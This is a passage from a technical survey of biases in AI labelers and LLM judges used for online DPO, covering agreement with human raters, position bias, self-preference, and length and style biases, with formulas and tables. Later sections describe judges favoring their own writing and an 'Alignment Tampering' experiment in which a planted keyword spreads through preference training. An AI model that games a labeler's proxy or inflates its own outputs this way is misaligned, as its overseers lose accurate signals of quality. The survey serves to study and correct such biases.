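With these invented numbers, a labeler that scores 82% on a benchmark is barely better than chance at predicting a person's choice in the training loop. Much of the drop occurs because people choose nearly at random when two responses are about equally good. The labeler's errors also do less harm on these pairs, since it matters little which response the policy learns to prefer.

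Benchmarks tend to leave out pairs of responses that are close in quality. Chi and colleagues removed ties and any two applications whose code differed by less than 5% of characters. For its factual questions, RewardBench 2 includes responses from a model told to insert subtle errors, and keeps a response only if two LLMs independently reached the same verdict on its accuracy. For its questions about staying on topic, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. A policy rarely makes that kind of mistake, so the scores of 97% and 98% on this part are weak evidence of performance on pairs in which both responses address the question. Liu and colleagues looked through several benchmarks and found that the pairs had a strong preference signal, though they didn't measure it.

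Direct measurements of agreement with people on two responses from the same policy during online DPO appear to be scarce. The nearest evidence comes from tests that control how close the responses are:

- On the RM-Bench pairs that match in style, a 70-billion-parameter reward model called INF-ORM got 80%, compared with 95% on the original RewardBench. Skywork's main release got 95% on the RM-Bench pairs, so a small difference isn't always a problem for a strong reward model. But RM-Bench plants a definite error in one response, while two samples from a policy may differ in several minor ways.
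- PPE's correctness questions come with 32 attempts each, which resembles sampling from a policy more than comparing two chatbots does. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 63% on these pairs and 92% on RewardBench. For Qwen3.6 27B the figures were 79% and 92%.
- In 23% of the pairs that Cao and colleagues collected, at least a third of the judges with a clear verdict took the minority side. Two judges agreed with each other on only 50% of those pairs, compared with 81% of the rest. Some of this gap follows from how the researchers selected the pairs, but it does mean that for nearly a quarter of the data, changing the judge would often change the label.

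The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* stayed accurate when judging responses from a single policy, but each response was either right or wrong, so the result applies better to mathematics than to chat.

Labelers should agree with humans more often on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scored of several responses, but the gain should be smaller than the scores suggest, because choosing pairs this way also favors responses that the labeler overrates.

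A developer can measure agreement during training by asking two people to label a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy. Their agreement with each other gives bounds on the highest agreement a labeler could reach, and the developer can compare the labeler's agreement with each person against those bounds. With 400 pairs and about 75% agreement, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a labeler that has kept its benchmark accuracy from one that has fallen to 60%.

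## Position bias and order-swapping

The order in which a judge sees two responses can change its verdict. To measure this position bias, researchers run each pair twice, once in each order, and compute the same-slot share, which is the percentage of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot both times (for example, A when A comes first and B when B comes first). A judge that responds only to content has a same-slot share of 0%, and one that always picks the second response has a share of 100%.

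If a judge picks the same slot in both orders of a pair, only one order gives the right label, so a label from a random order is right half the time. If this happens on a share $f$ of pairs, accuracy from one random order cannot exceed $1 - f/2$. A judge with a share of 30% can therefore label at most 85% of pairs correctly when it sees each pair once.

The measure also picks up random inconsistency. Suppose a judge has no position bias but samples its verdicts, choosing response A 60% of the time in either order. The same slot will win twice on 48% of such pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) by chance. Researchers avoid this by reading the judge's probabilities or by making its output deterministic. Checking which slot wins also helps, because chance favors both slots equally, while position bias favors one.

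### Measurements on PaLM 2 and on newer judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) measured the same-slot share for three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023. Each judge wrote out its reasoning, then compared two summaries of a Reddit post. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three newer judges on pairs of news summaries. The table shows both sets of results.

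| Judge | Same slot wins in both orders | Slot that usually wins those pairs | Highest possible accuracy from one random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First (94%) | 91% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) | 90% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second (99%) | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | Second (91%) | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11% | Second (64%) | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | Second (99.9%) | 60% |

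The shares for the three newer judges assume a total of 1,000 pairs, the number used in the main experiments of *BayesJudge*. The paper lists how many pairs each judge's verdict changed on when the order changed, but does not give the total alongside. The total cannot be the 800-pair training portion, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs.

Lee and colleagues suggested that larger models are more capable and so judge the content more faithfully. Their figures fit that idea, although the largest model favored the first slot and the two smaller ones favored the second. Their test set was also easy because, for summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human annotator had a strong preference. This left out most close pairs, where order matters most.

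The newer results don't show steady progress. Out of 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on one. Most of the remaining changes were cases where it declared a tie in one order only. Swapping the order left its verdict unchanged on only 92 pairs. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it asked for a single letter with no reasoning. But Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, also found Claude Haiku 4.5 to be one of five order-sensitive judges among the 21 they tested, based on over 410,000 judgments on three other benchmarks.

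A developer can't infer a judge's position bias from its age, size or general ability, and has to measure it with the actual prompt. With 300 pairs judged in both orders, the standard error on a share of 20% of the pairs is about 2 percentage points.

### The bias as a constant in the Bradley-Terry model

The standard statistical model treats position as a bonus. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between A and B, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, and let the judge add a constant $b$ to whichever response comes first:

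$$P(A \text{ wins} \mid A \text{ first}) = \sigma(\Delta + b), \qquad P(A \text{ wins} \mid A \text{ second}) = \sigma(\Delta - b)$$

Cai and colleagues fit one constant $b$ for each judge. It is positive if the judge leans towards the first slot and negative if the judge leans towards the second.

Suppose A is better than B by 0.4 in log-odds, and the first slot adds 1.0. A wins with probability $\sigma(1.4) = 0.80$ when it comes first and $\sigma(-0.6) = 0.35$ when it comes second, so it wins 0.58 of the time if the order is random. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders instead gives 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$ is exactly the probability that A would win without the bias.

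A bonus of 1.0 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues estimated $b/2$ for their three judges. Doubling their estimates gives $b$ values of −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With $b = -4.7$, the second of two equally good responses would win about 99% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

For some pairs, however, the order effect depends on the particular responses, and a correction based on a single constant will miss this. All three judges ran at temperature zero, where they nearly always give their most likely answer. If the constant were the whole effect, a judge would pick the same slot in both orders only when the two responses differ by less than $|b|$, and it would always be the same slot. But GPT-4o-mini picked the first slot in both orders on 27 pairs and the second on 273. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the first on 38 and the second on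 68, although the uncertainty range for its constant includes zero.

### Random order and averaging

Choosing the order at random for each pair needs no extra calls and removes any link between a response's position and its content, but it leaves the errors in the labels. In the worked example, A's margin over a coin flip falls from 0.099 to 0.078. The number of pairs needed to get the same signal is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so the policy would need about 1.6 times as many. If the bonus were 3.0, the margin would be 0.018 and the policy would need about 29 times as many. Random order is therefore enough for a judge with slight position bias but very wasteful for one with strong bias.

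Those figures assume that the judge samples its verdicts from its probabilities. Many labeling scripts take the most likely verdict instead. In the example, that verdict is A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so randomizing the order makes both labels equally likely. The same happens on every pair whose responses differ by less than the bonus.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the constant. Averaging the probabilities, as Lee et al. and Guo et al. did, still distorts the size of the preference, giving 0.58 instead of 0.60 in the example.

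For standard DPO, averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives the same winner as averaging their log-odds. Two probabilities average more than one half exactly when their log-odds average more than zero, because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(v) > 1$ exactly when $u > -v$. The choice therefore doesn't affect the DPO loss, which uses only the winner from the judge's output.

The choice does matter for methods that use the size of the preference. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the averaged probabilities, and the SPPO loss trains the policy directly on win probabilities. If A is better by 2.0 and the bonus is 3.0, the averaged probability is 0.63, while the probability without bias is 0.88. The averages are also not additive. With the same bonus, a quality difference of 1.0 appears as 0.20 in log-odds, so a difference of 2.0 should appear as 0.40, but it appears as 0.54. Cai and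 colleagues point out that no single set of quality scores can generally reproduce such averages.

Averaging also requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it cancels only the part of the order effect that is the same size in both orders. Suppose a judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the first response only if that response opens with a direct answer, and only A does. A then gets the bonus when it comes first, but B never gets one. The averaged log-odds overstate A's advantage by 0.5, so A can win even if it is slightly worse.

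### Dropping inconsistent pairs

If the judge returns only a written verdict, a developer can still run both orders and keep a pair only when the judge picks the same response both times. This cancels the constant. When verdicts are sampled, the remaining labels are also more accurate than a single unbiased verdict. In the example, the judge picks A in both orders 28% of the time and B in both orders 13% of the time, so A wins 69% of the kept pairs, compared with 60% for a single unbiased verdict.

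The drawback is the number of pairs lost, and the loss is uneven. The table shows the share of pairs kept with a bonus of 1.0, by how far apart the two responses are.

| Difference in quality | Pairs kept if the judge samples its verdicts | Pairs kept if it gives its most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | None |
| 0.4 | 41% | None |
| 1.5 | 60% | All |
| 3 | 87% | All |

The rule is most likely to remove the closest pairs. At temperature zero, when the judge gives its most likely verdict, the rule removes every pair whose responses differ by less than the bonus and keeps the rest.

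Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped is a serious problem in online DPO, where the two responses tend to be close in quality. Suppose the quality differences between responses from unrelated models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A judge that has a position bonus of 1.0 and gives its most likely verdict would be inconsistent on 38% of those pairs. If the standard deviation for two samples from one policy is 0.5, it would be inconsistent on 95% of them. A developer who tests the rule on a public benchmark could conclude that it discards about a third of the data, then lose nearly all of it in training. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the summarization prompt in *BayesJudge*, the rule would keep at most 92 of 1,000 pairs, even though those summaries came from different systems.

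Some of the pairs the rule removes are near-ties, which carry little information. But in most of the pairs that remain, one response has an obvious fault, such as refusing or stopping halfway. A policy trained only on these pairs would probably learn to avoid such faults but learn little about how to improve a typical answer.

Developers can also keep inconsistent pairs and mark them as ties. Standard DPO has no way to use a tie, so this helps only with losses that accept a probability of one half, or when the labels will be used to train a reward model. Marking all inconsistent pairs as ties also combines pairs whose responses are equally good with pairs where the judge's position bias outweighs a real difference. Allowing the judge to answer "tie" helps separate these cases, because two ties can then be distinguished from two wins for the same position.

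Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can show how often an annotator would choose a tie if allowed to. If an annotator picks A 60% of the time when a tie isn't an option, the true preferences could be 60% for A and 40% for B, or 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for a tie.

### Training the judge on swapped pairs

A developer who trains the labeler can address position bias before labeling starts. If the preferred response comes first in 55% of the training pairs, a judge can reduce its loss by learning to favor the first slot by about 0.2 in log-odds, regardless of content. Shuffling the order, as Dong and colleagues did for their pairwise model, removes this imbalance on average. Including every pair in both orders, known as swap augmentation, removes it exactly but doubles the number of training examples.

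Neither method forces the judge to give the same verdict on a given pair in both orders. Even after training on shuffled pairs, the ranker behind PairRM still changed its verdict on up to one pair in ten when the order was swapped. The DPO stage of *FairJudge* directly targets sensitivity to order.

Training the judge to be consistent adds no computation at labeling time, which is its main advantage over averaging. However, a judge that is consistent on its training pairs may be less consistent on the policy's later responses, so a developer should still measure the same-slot share as the policy trains. Developers also cannot train a prompted judge that they can reach only through a commercial service.

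Training a scalar reward model on the judge's labels has a similar effect, because a scalar model scores each response separately and so has no position bias of its own. The judge's position errors partly average out during fitting if the response order was random, but if the order depended on some feature of the responses, the reward model will learn to reward that feature.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

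If the first position adds a known constant to a response's log-odds, the labeler can subtract it from the result of a single comparison. With a constant of 1.0, the first response should win only if the judge gives it a probability above 0.73, since $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$. A developer could measure the constant by judging a few hundred pairs in both orders, then label the remaining pairs with one call each.

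Cai and colleagues worked out when the data reveal the constant. The simplest way is to show one pair in both orders, but a circle of comparisons also works. Suppose a judge compares three responses, each of which comes first once:

1. With A first, the log-odds of A over B are 1.4.
2. With B first, the log-odds of B over C are 0.7.
3. With C first, the log-odds of C over A are 0.9.

The true quality differences around a circle must add up to zero, because the circle ends where it started. The total here is 3.0, so each of the three comparisons must include a bonus of 1.0. Subtracting the bonuses gives quality differences of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. A is therefore the best response by a small margin, and B is the worst.

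The method fails if the order is tied to what the developer wants to compare. If every comparison puts the new policy's response first and the old policy's second, the verdicts are the same whether the new policy is better by 1.0 or the judge adds 1.0 to the first response. More data in the same order can't separate the two explanations.

DIAL estimates the constants and uses them to rank models. Cai and colleagues tested it with the five order-sensitive judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, after changing the data so that nearly all comparisons used one order and only 5% were swapped. A ranking method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL stayed stable. It also stayed stable after they added eight artificial judges that picked by slot alone. But these benchmarks compare only 5 to 20 models, each in many comparisons. In online DPO every response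 is new and appears in only a few comparisons, so the constant can be reused across prompts but the quality estimates can't.

In online DPO, a developer could correct for a judge's average position bias without swapping the responses. If both responses are independent samples from one policy and their order is random, neither slot has better responses on average, so any average advantage for the first slot must come from the judge. The developer could take the mean log-odds for the first slot over a large batch and subtract it from each pair's log-odds. This would correct only the constant part of the effect, and neither *DIAL* nor *BayesJudge* tests it.

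BayesJudge estimates the position constants together with each human rater's error patterns, and returns probabilities for A, B and a tie instead of a single label. Its estimates are less accurate than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues simulated one judge with no position bias and one with a strong bias of 2.0 on their scale. The method estimated 0.01 for the first and only 1.40 for the second, so subtracting the estimate would leave 30% of the second judge's bias. This may be partly because the method starts by assuming that the constants are probably close to zero. If so, its estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 may also be too small.

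Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining judges with opposite position biases, saying that a pair of such judges beat every judge used alone. Their results don't quite support this, because the judge that favored the second slot had a final error of 0.078 alone, compared with 0.082 for the pair.

### What position bias does to the policy

The effect of position bias on training depends on how the code orders the responses. If both are independent samples from the policy and their order is arbitrary, a response's position is unrelated to its content, so the bias adds mostly random error. On pairs where the bias decides the label, either response is equally likely to be labeled the winner. The DPO loss on such pairs is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities, so the bias wastes labels and slows learning but doesn't teach the policy a false preference.

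If the order follows some feature of the responses, the same lean becomes a systematic error. This can easily happen by accident:

- **Sampling temperature.** Dong and colleagues sampled half of each prompt's responses at a higher temperature. If a script saves the low-temperature responses first and sends them to the judge in that order, a bonus of 1.0 makes the low-temperature response win 73% of comparisons between equally good responses. The policy would learn to write more predictable text.
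- **Score.** A developer may use a reward model to pick the best and worst responses and an LLM judge to check the choice. If the best one always comes first, a judge that favors the first slot will tend to confirm the reward model's errors, and the two labelers will seem to agree. A judge that favors the second slot will reject correct choices.
- **Source model.** When a pair combines the policy's response with one from an earlier policy or another model, a fixed order trains the policy towards or away from that source regardless of quality.

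Response order can also distort measurements of agreement. Preference datasets often store the preferred response first. A judge that favors the second response as strongly as Claude Haiku 4.5 does would look almost useless if it read the pairs in that order, and very accurate if the order were reversed.

Randomizing the order is therefore the minimum precaution, since it requires no extra judge calls and prevents position bias from causing systematic errors. It is less clear whether averaging both orders produces a better policy than random order. A direct test would train two policies with the same judge, one on single-order labels and one on averaged labels. Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained their policies on averaged labels, so we can't tell from their results what averaging contributed. Zhang and colleagues left the use of their method for training data to future work.

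The closest evidence on whether averaging over both orders improves the trained policy is indirect. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position on 56% of pairs when the responses were swapped. Lee and colleagues averaged its labels over the two orders, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a policy with it. People preferred that policy to the fine-tuned starting model 68% of the time. A heavily biased judge's labels can therefore still be useful for training once averaged, but without a policy trained on single-order labels for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain depended on averaging.

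### Order effects in rubric and listwise prompts

Scoring each response separately avoids bias toward the first or second response, but not every order effect. A prompt that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means is in effect a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favor options because of their place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges with ten orderings of the list, in which each score appeared in each place equally often. Without bias, each place would get 20% of the choices. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time and the last 17% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each place close to 20% of the time. Larger models were not always less biased, since Gemma 3 27B was more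 biased overall than the 12-billion-parameter version.

This bias distorts the scale. It does not directly favor either response in a pair, because the judge rates both with the same list of scores. If the list ends with 5 and the judge favors the last option, more responses get a 5 and more pairs tie.

When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average score depended on its place in the list. The largest shift was 0.8 points on the five-point scale, for Qwen3.5 9B.

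Option order affects which response scores highest. When Xu and colleagues compared scores from a fixed option order with scores averaged over ten orders, the top response out of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be ties that averaging broke. The fixed-order scores came from repeating one prompt at temperature zero, so they are mostly whole numbers, and several responses probably shared the highest score. Even so, a developer who builds DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses would train on different pairs depending on whether the scores were averaged over orders.

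Averaging over several orders reduces the bias, and random orders did about as well as balanced ones. On the two datasets with human ratings, three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. Averaging improved agreement mainly for the judges with strong biases. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, while adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

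A listwise prompt asks the judge to rank several responses at once, so there are more possible orders to balance than with a pair. Four responses have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each response in each position once. This would take four calls, compared with twelve for comparing every pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues found that three to five orders are usually enough, but they tested only the order of score options and criteria, so their finding may not apply to lists of complete responses.

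## Self-preference, length and style biases

Showing two responses in random order cancels a judge's preference for a position, but not a preference that depends on the text. A judge may favor responses that it wrote itself or that are long or full of bullet points, and these preferences cause systematic errors whichever response comes first.

### Do judges favor their own writing?

Much of the research on self-preference starts from an experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with each pair shown in both orders.

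Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of these summaries, so they compared the judges with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged quality the same way, the probability that GPT-4 gives to its own summaries and the probability that GPT-3.5 gives to its own would add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair of judges, so at least one judge in each pair favored its own summaries.

When each model was asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them. Labeling each summary with a source gave more direct evidence. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summary labeled with their own name, even when the label was false. On the other dataset, the labels made no clear difference.

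A simpler explanation for self-preference is that models favor familiar text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. The language models they tested rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the text was their own. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so this bias alone would produce self-preference.

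Familiarity doesn't fully explain judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and the judge's preference. At equal perplexity, the judge still favored English.

### How much of the effect is uncertainty

A judge often can't identify the right answer to a hard question, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies with a control for this. For prompts where the judge's own response was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally bad response from another model and measured how much less probability the judge gave to the replacement.

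Across all the experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance after correcting for it. On AlpacaEval prompts, for example, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior response a probability of 37.6%, but only 4.9 points of that depended on having written the response.

The part that remained varied by judge. On AlpacaEval it was about zero for Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, 9 points for the 14-billion version, 12 for the 32-billion version and 23 for Gemma 2 9B. Two other papers also found large differences. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from 38% below to 90% above the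 ratings other judges gave them.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer judges on questions with definite answers, such as whether a program passes a given test. For programs that failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own code by the rate at which it wrongly passed code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They repeated the measurement on medical conversations, using a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

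| Judge | Accuracy on code | Self-preference ratio, code | Self-preference ratio, medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The ratio for GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks, because a judge with 97% accuracy makes few errors of any kind. The ratio is also high partly because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, a control similar to the one Roytburg and colleagues used. The ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

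Self-preference may have less to do with authorship than with a model making the same mistakes when it writes and when it judges. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a reduction when they applied their control. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort left GPT-5's self-preference ratio about the same.

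### What remains when one policy writes both responses

In online DPO, the judge usually compares two samples from the same policy. Its log-odds for response A over response B can be written as

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta + a\,(s_A - s_B) + c\,(f_A - f_B)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality, $s$ is 1 if the judge or a related model wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and $f$ measures some feature of the text, such as its length. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly authorship and the feature affect the judge's preference. If one policy wrote both responses, $s_A = s_B$ and the author term is zero. The feature term can still be nonzero, because two samples from one policy can differ in length, tone and formatting.

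Familiarity belongs in the feature term. One of the two samples will usually read more like the judge's own writing, and if the judge favors that one, the policy learns to write like the judge without seeing its text. A judge can also favor text that it believes it wrote. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program. On the judges' own code, the self-preference ratio was 1.9 for programs they identified as theirs and 0.7 for the rest. A judge seems to respond to whether a text looks like its own, which can vary between two samples from a single policy.

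The author term returns when developers pair the policy's response with one from a stronger model, especially if that model is also the judge, and it pushes every label in the same direction. In standard DPO, this matters mainly in close cases. A surplus of 12 points, like that of Qwen2.5 32B, raises a response's win probability from a deserved 45% to 57%, so it wins, but a response that deserves 20% gets 32% and still loses. The policy would learn to copy the stronger model even on some prompts where its own answer was slightly better. Using a judge unrelated to either model avoids most of this bias.

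### Self-rewarding loops

When the policy labels its own responses, the author term is zero for the same reason as before, but what is familiar to the judge now changes with the policy. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 times the log-probability of each response to its score. This preference is slight, since a response 2.5 times as probable as another of equal quality would win only 52% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for these labels squares the old probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If a policy gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the next policy gives them 66%, 24% and 11% of the time. If that policy judges the next round and also serves as its reference model, the shares become 87%, 11% and 2%. If a frozen copy of the original policy judged that round instead, the most common answer would reach only 78%.

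One round of real training rarely gets that close to the minimum of the loss, but the calculation shows why a self-rewarding loop can lose variety faster than a loop with a fixed judge. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training against a judge degenerate sooner, but they left testing this to future work.

### Length and formatting

Length bias affects scalar reward models, pairwise rankers and LLM judges. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe it as one result of optimizing a proxy for quality instead of quality itself. The table gives a rough idea of how much length bias can inflate results. It lists AlpacaEval gains over the original Mistral 7B model after three rounds in experiments that used PairRM as the labeler, with and without the length correction.

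| Policy | Increase in length | Gain in plain win rate | Gain after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 29% | 16.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Iterative DPO, rerun | 31% | 8.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 63% | 15.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Iterative IPO | 65% | 7.8 points | 3.0 points |

Correcting for length removes between 30% and 62% of the gain. That reduction reflects the evaluator, a GPT-4 model, as much as it reflects PairRM. Some of the extra length may also have improved the answers, in which case the correction removes too much.

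Longer answers are sometimes better, so a labeler that ignored length entirely would sometimes be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response was usually the more verbose one in Nectar, a set of chat responses, and usually the less verbose one on PPE's correctness questions. Judges also differ in how much weight they give to style. Cao and colleagues estimated that Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

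Benchmarks built to expose style bias can have a style pattern of their own. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, style differed so clearly that it made the correct labels easy to predict. A labeler could therefore do well on such pairs by learning to penalize attractive formatting, which would be a different bias.

Online AI feedback made the policy's summaries longer, so Guo and colleagues accounted for length in their human evaluation. They sorted each model's summaries into six groups by length and compared the human ratings at similar lengths. Online DPO's summaries still scored higher than those from the other methods, so length alone doesn't account for the improvement. However, this comparison doesn't show whether a summary is long because it covers more of the post or because it repeats itself.

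The cleanest way to measure a style bias is to change one feature of a response and keep the content the same. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, did this with 1,000 pairs in which only one response contained the word "AI". Their reward model, trained on skewed preference data, gave responses with the word an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference of 0.61 means that a response with the word would beat an equally good one without it about 65% of the time. Developers can use the same method to test any labeler for a preference for bullet points or confident openings.

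### How a small preference grows

A labeler's slight preference for a feature can turn into a strong habit in the policy, because the DPO loss divides the preference by $\beta$:

1. Suppose the labeler adds 0.2 to the log-odds of any response with a bulleted list. Between two equally good responses, the one with the list wins 55% of the time.
2. The DPO loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the difference in $m$, the change in log-probability from the reference model, equals the labeler's log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in $m$ is 2.
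3. The odds that the policy writes a list are therefore multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the reference model uses lists in 20% of its responses, the trained policy uses them in 65%.
4. If the trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 again.

Length grows in a similar way. Suppose the labeler adds 0.2 for every 100 extra tokens, and the lengths of the policy's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 tokens. At the lowest loss, the average length rises each round by 0.002 times the variance, divided by $\beta$, which is 72 tokens. The table tracks both features, assuming training reaches the lowest loss in every round and neither feature affects quality.

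| Round | Responses with a list | Pairs in which only one response has a list | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 32% | 200 |
| 1 | 65% | 46% | 272 |
| 2 | 93% | 13% | 344 |
| 3 | 99% | 2% | 416 |

In this simplified model, a frozen reference keeps the damage at its first-round values, however many rounds follow. Dong and colleagues used a frozen reference, while SPPO measures change from the policy at the start of each round. A larger $\beta$ also reduces the damage, but it slows learning from correct preferences by the same proportion.

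In later rounds, once nearly every response has a list, few pairs include one response with a list and one without, so the policy's preference for lists stops growing. The habit is then hard to undo, because even a labeler that disliked lists would rarely be given a response without one. But the preference for length can keep growing, because one of two responses will almost always be longer.

A feature can also spread when the labeler has no preference for it. Hahm and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its bad ones didn't, mainly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you". The policy then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did.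 DPO on these pairs raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself. It chose the better answers, and the policy learned to copy their other features too, including the keyword. People who labeled 1,000 of the prompts showed nearly the same pattern, so replacing the LLM judge with human labelers wouldn't have solved the problem.

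The experiment demonstrates a mechanism rather than measuring an ordinary training run. Hahm and colleagues built the link between keyword and quality into the policy, and say it is an open question whether such links arise naturally. Their bad answers were also extremely bad, because they were written to be unhelpful and harmful. When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 responses with a reward model still raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33%. With no difference in quality, the share didn't rise.

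Their DPO run used one batch of pairs from the starting policy, so it wasn't online DPO. They also ran five rounds of a different method, each time retraining a reward model on all the pairs collected so far and then training the original policy against it with reinforcement learning. The keyword took over in the first three rounds, spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely held back in the fifth. By then, most of the new pairs had the keyword in both responses, as in the last rows of the table, so they gave the reward model less evidence linking it to quality. The policy's win rate also rose more slowly. Restarting from the original policy each round was probably important, since a loop that continued from the latest policy would have started the fifth round with the keyword already in nearly every response.

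### Corrections and how well they work

The most common correction for length bias in a reward model is a penalty per character or token, like the one Dong and colleagues tried. The penalty should match the labeler's bias, not the total effect of length, or it will also lower the scores of answers that are longer for a good reason. With an LLM judge, a developer can ask for short answers in the prompt, though this can lower quality too.

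Another option is to balance the pairs. If the labeler prefers the longer response in 70% of the pairs, a developer can drop some of those until the share is 50%. Length then no longer predicts the label, but the developer loses more than half of the pairs that favored longer responses, including some in which the extra length was useful. The developer also has to repeat the process for every feature that causes trouble.

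Some reward models are designed to ignore irrelevant features without a list of them. Hahm and colleagues tested three on their keyword policy, using reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | Approach | Highest share of responses with the keyword | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | Trains on altered data to separate relevant from irrelevant features | 67% | 70% |
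| InfoRM | Limits how much information the model can use | 59% | 64% |

The two that limited the keyword also lost much of the improvement in quality. This test was unusually hard because the keyword and answer quality were almost inseparable in the training data.

The usual remedy for self-preference is a panel of judges from different model families. On code, replacing GPT-5's verdicts with a majority vote of five judges lowered its ratio from 20.2 to 4.2. The panel also wrongly passed GPT-5's code more often than unrelated code, partly because judges from different companies make some of the same mistakes. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, the judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families on a panel. They also found more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in scoring each response against a rubric, but they tested this only on open-weight judges.

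### When the labeler also evaluates

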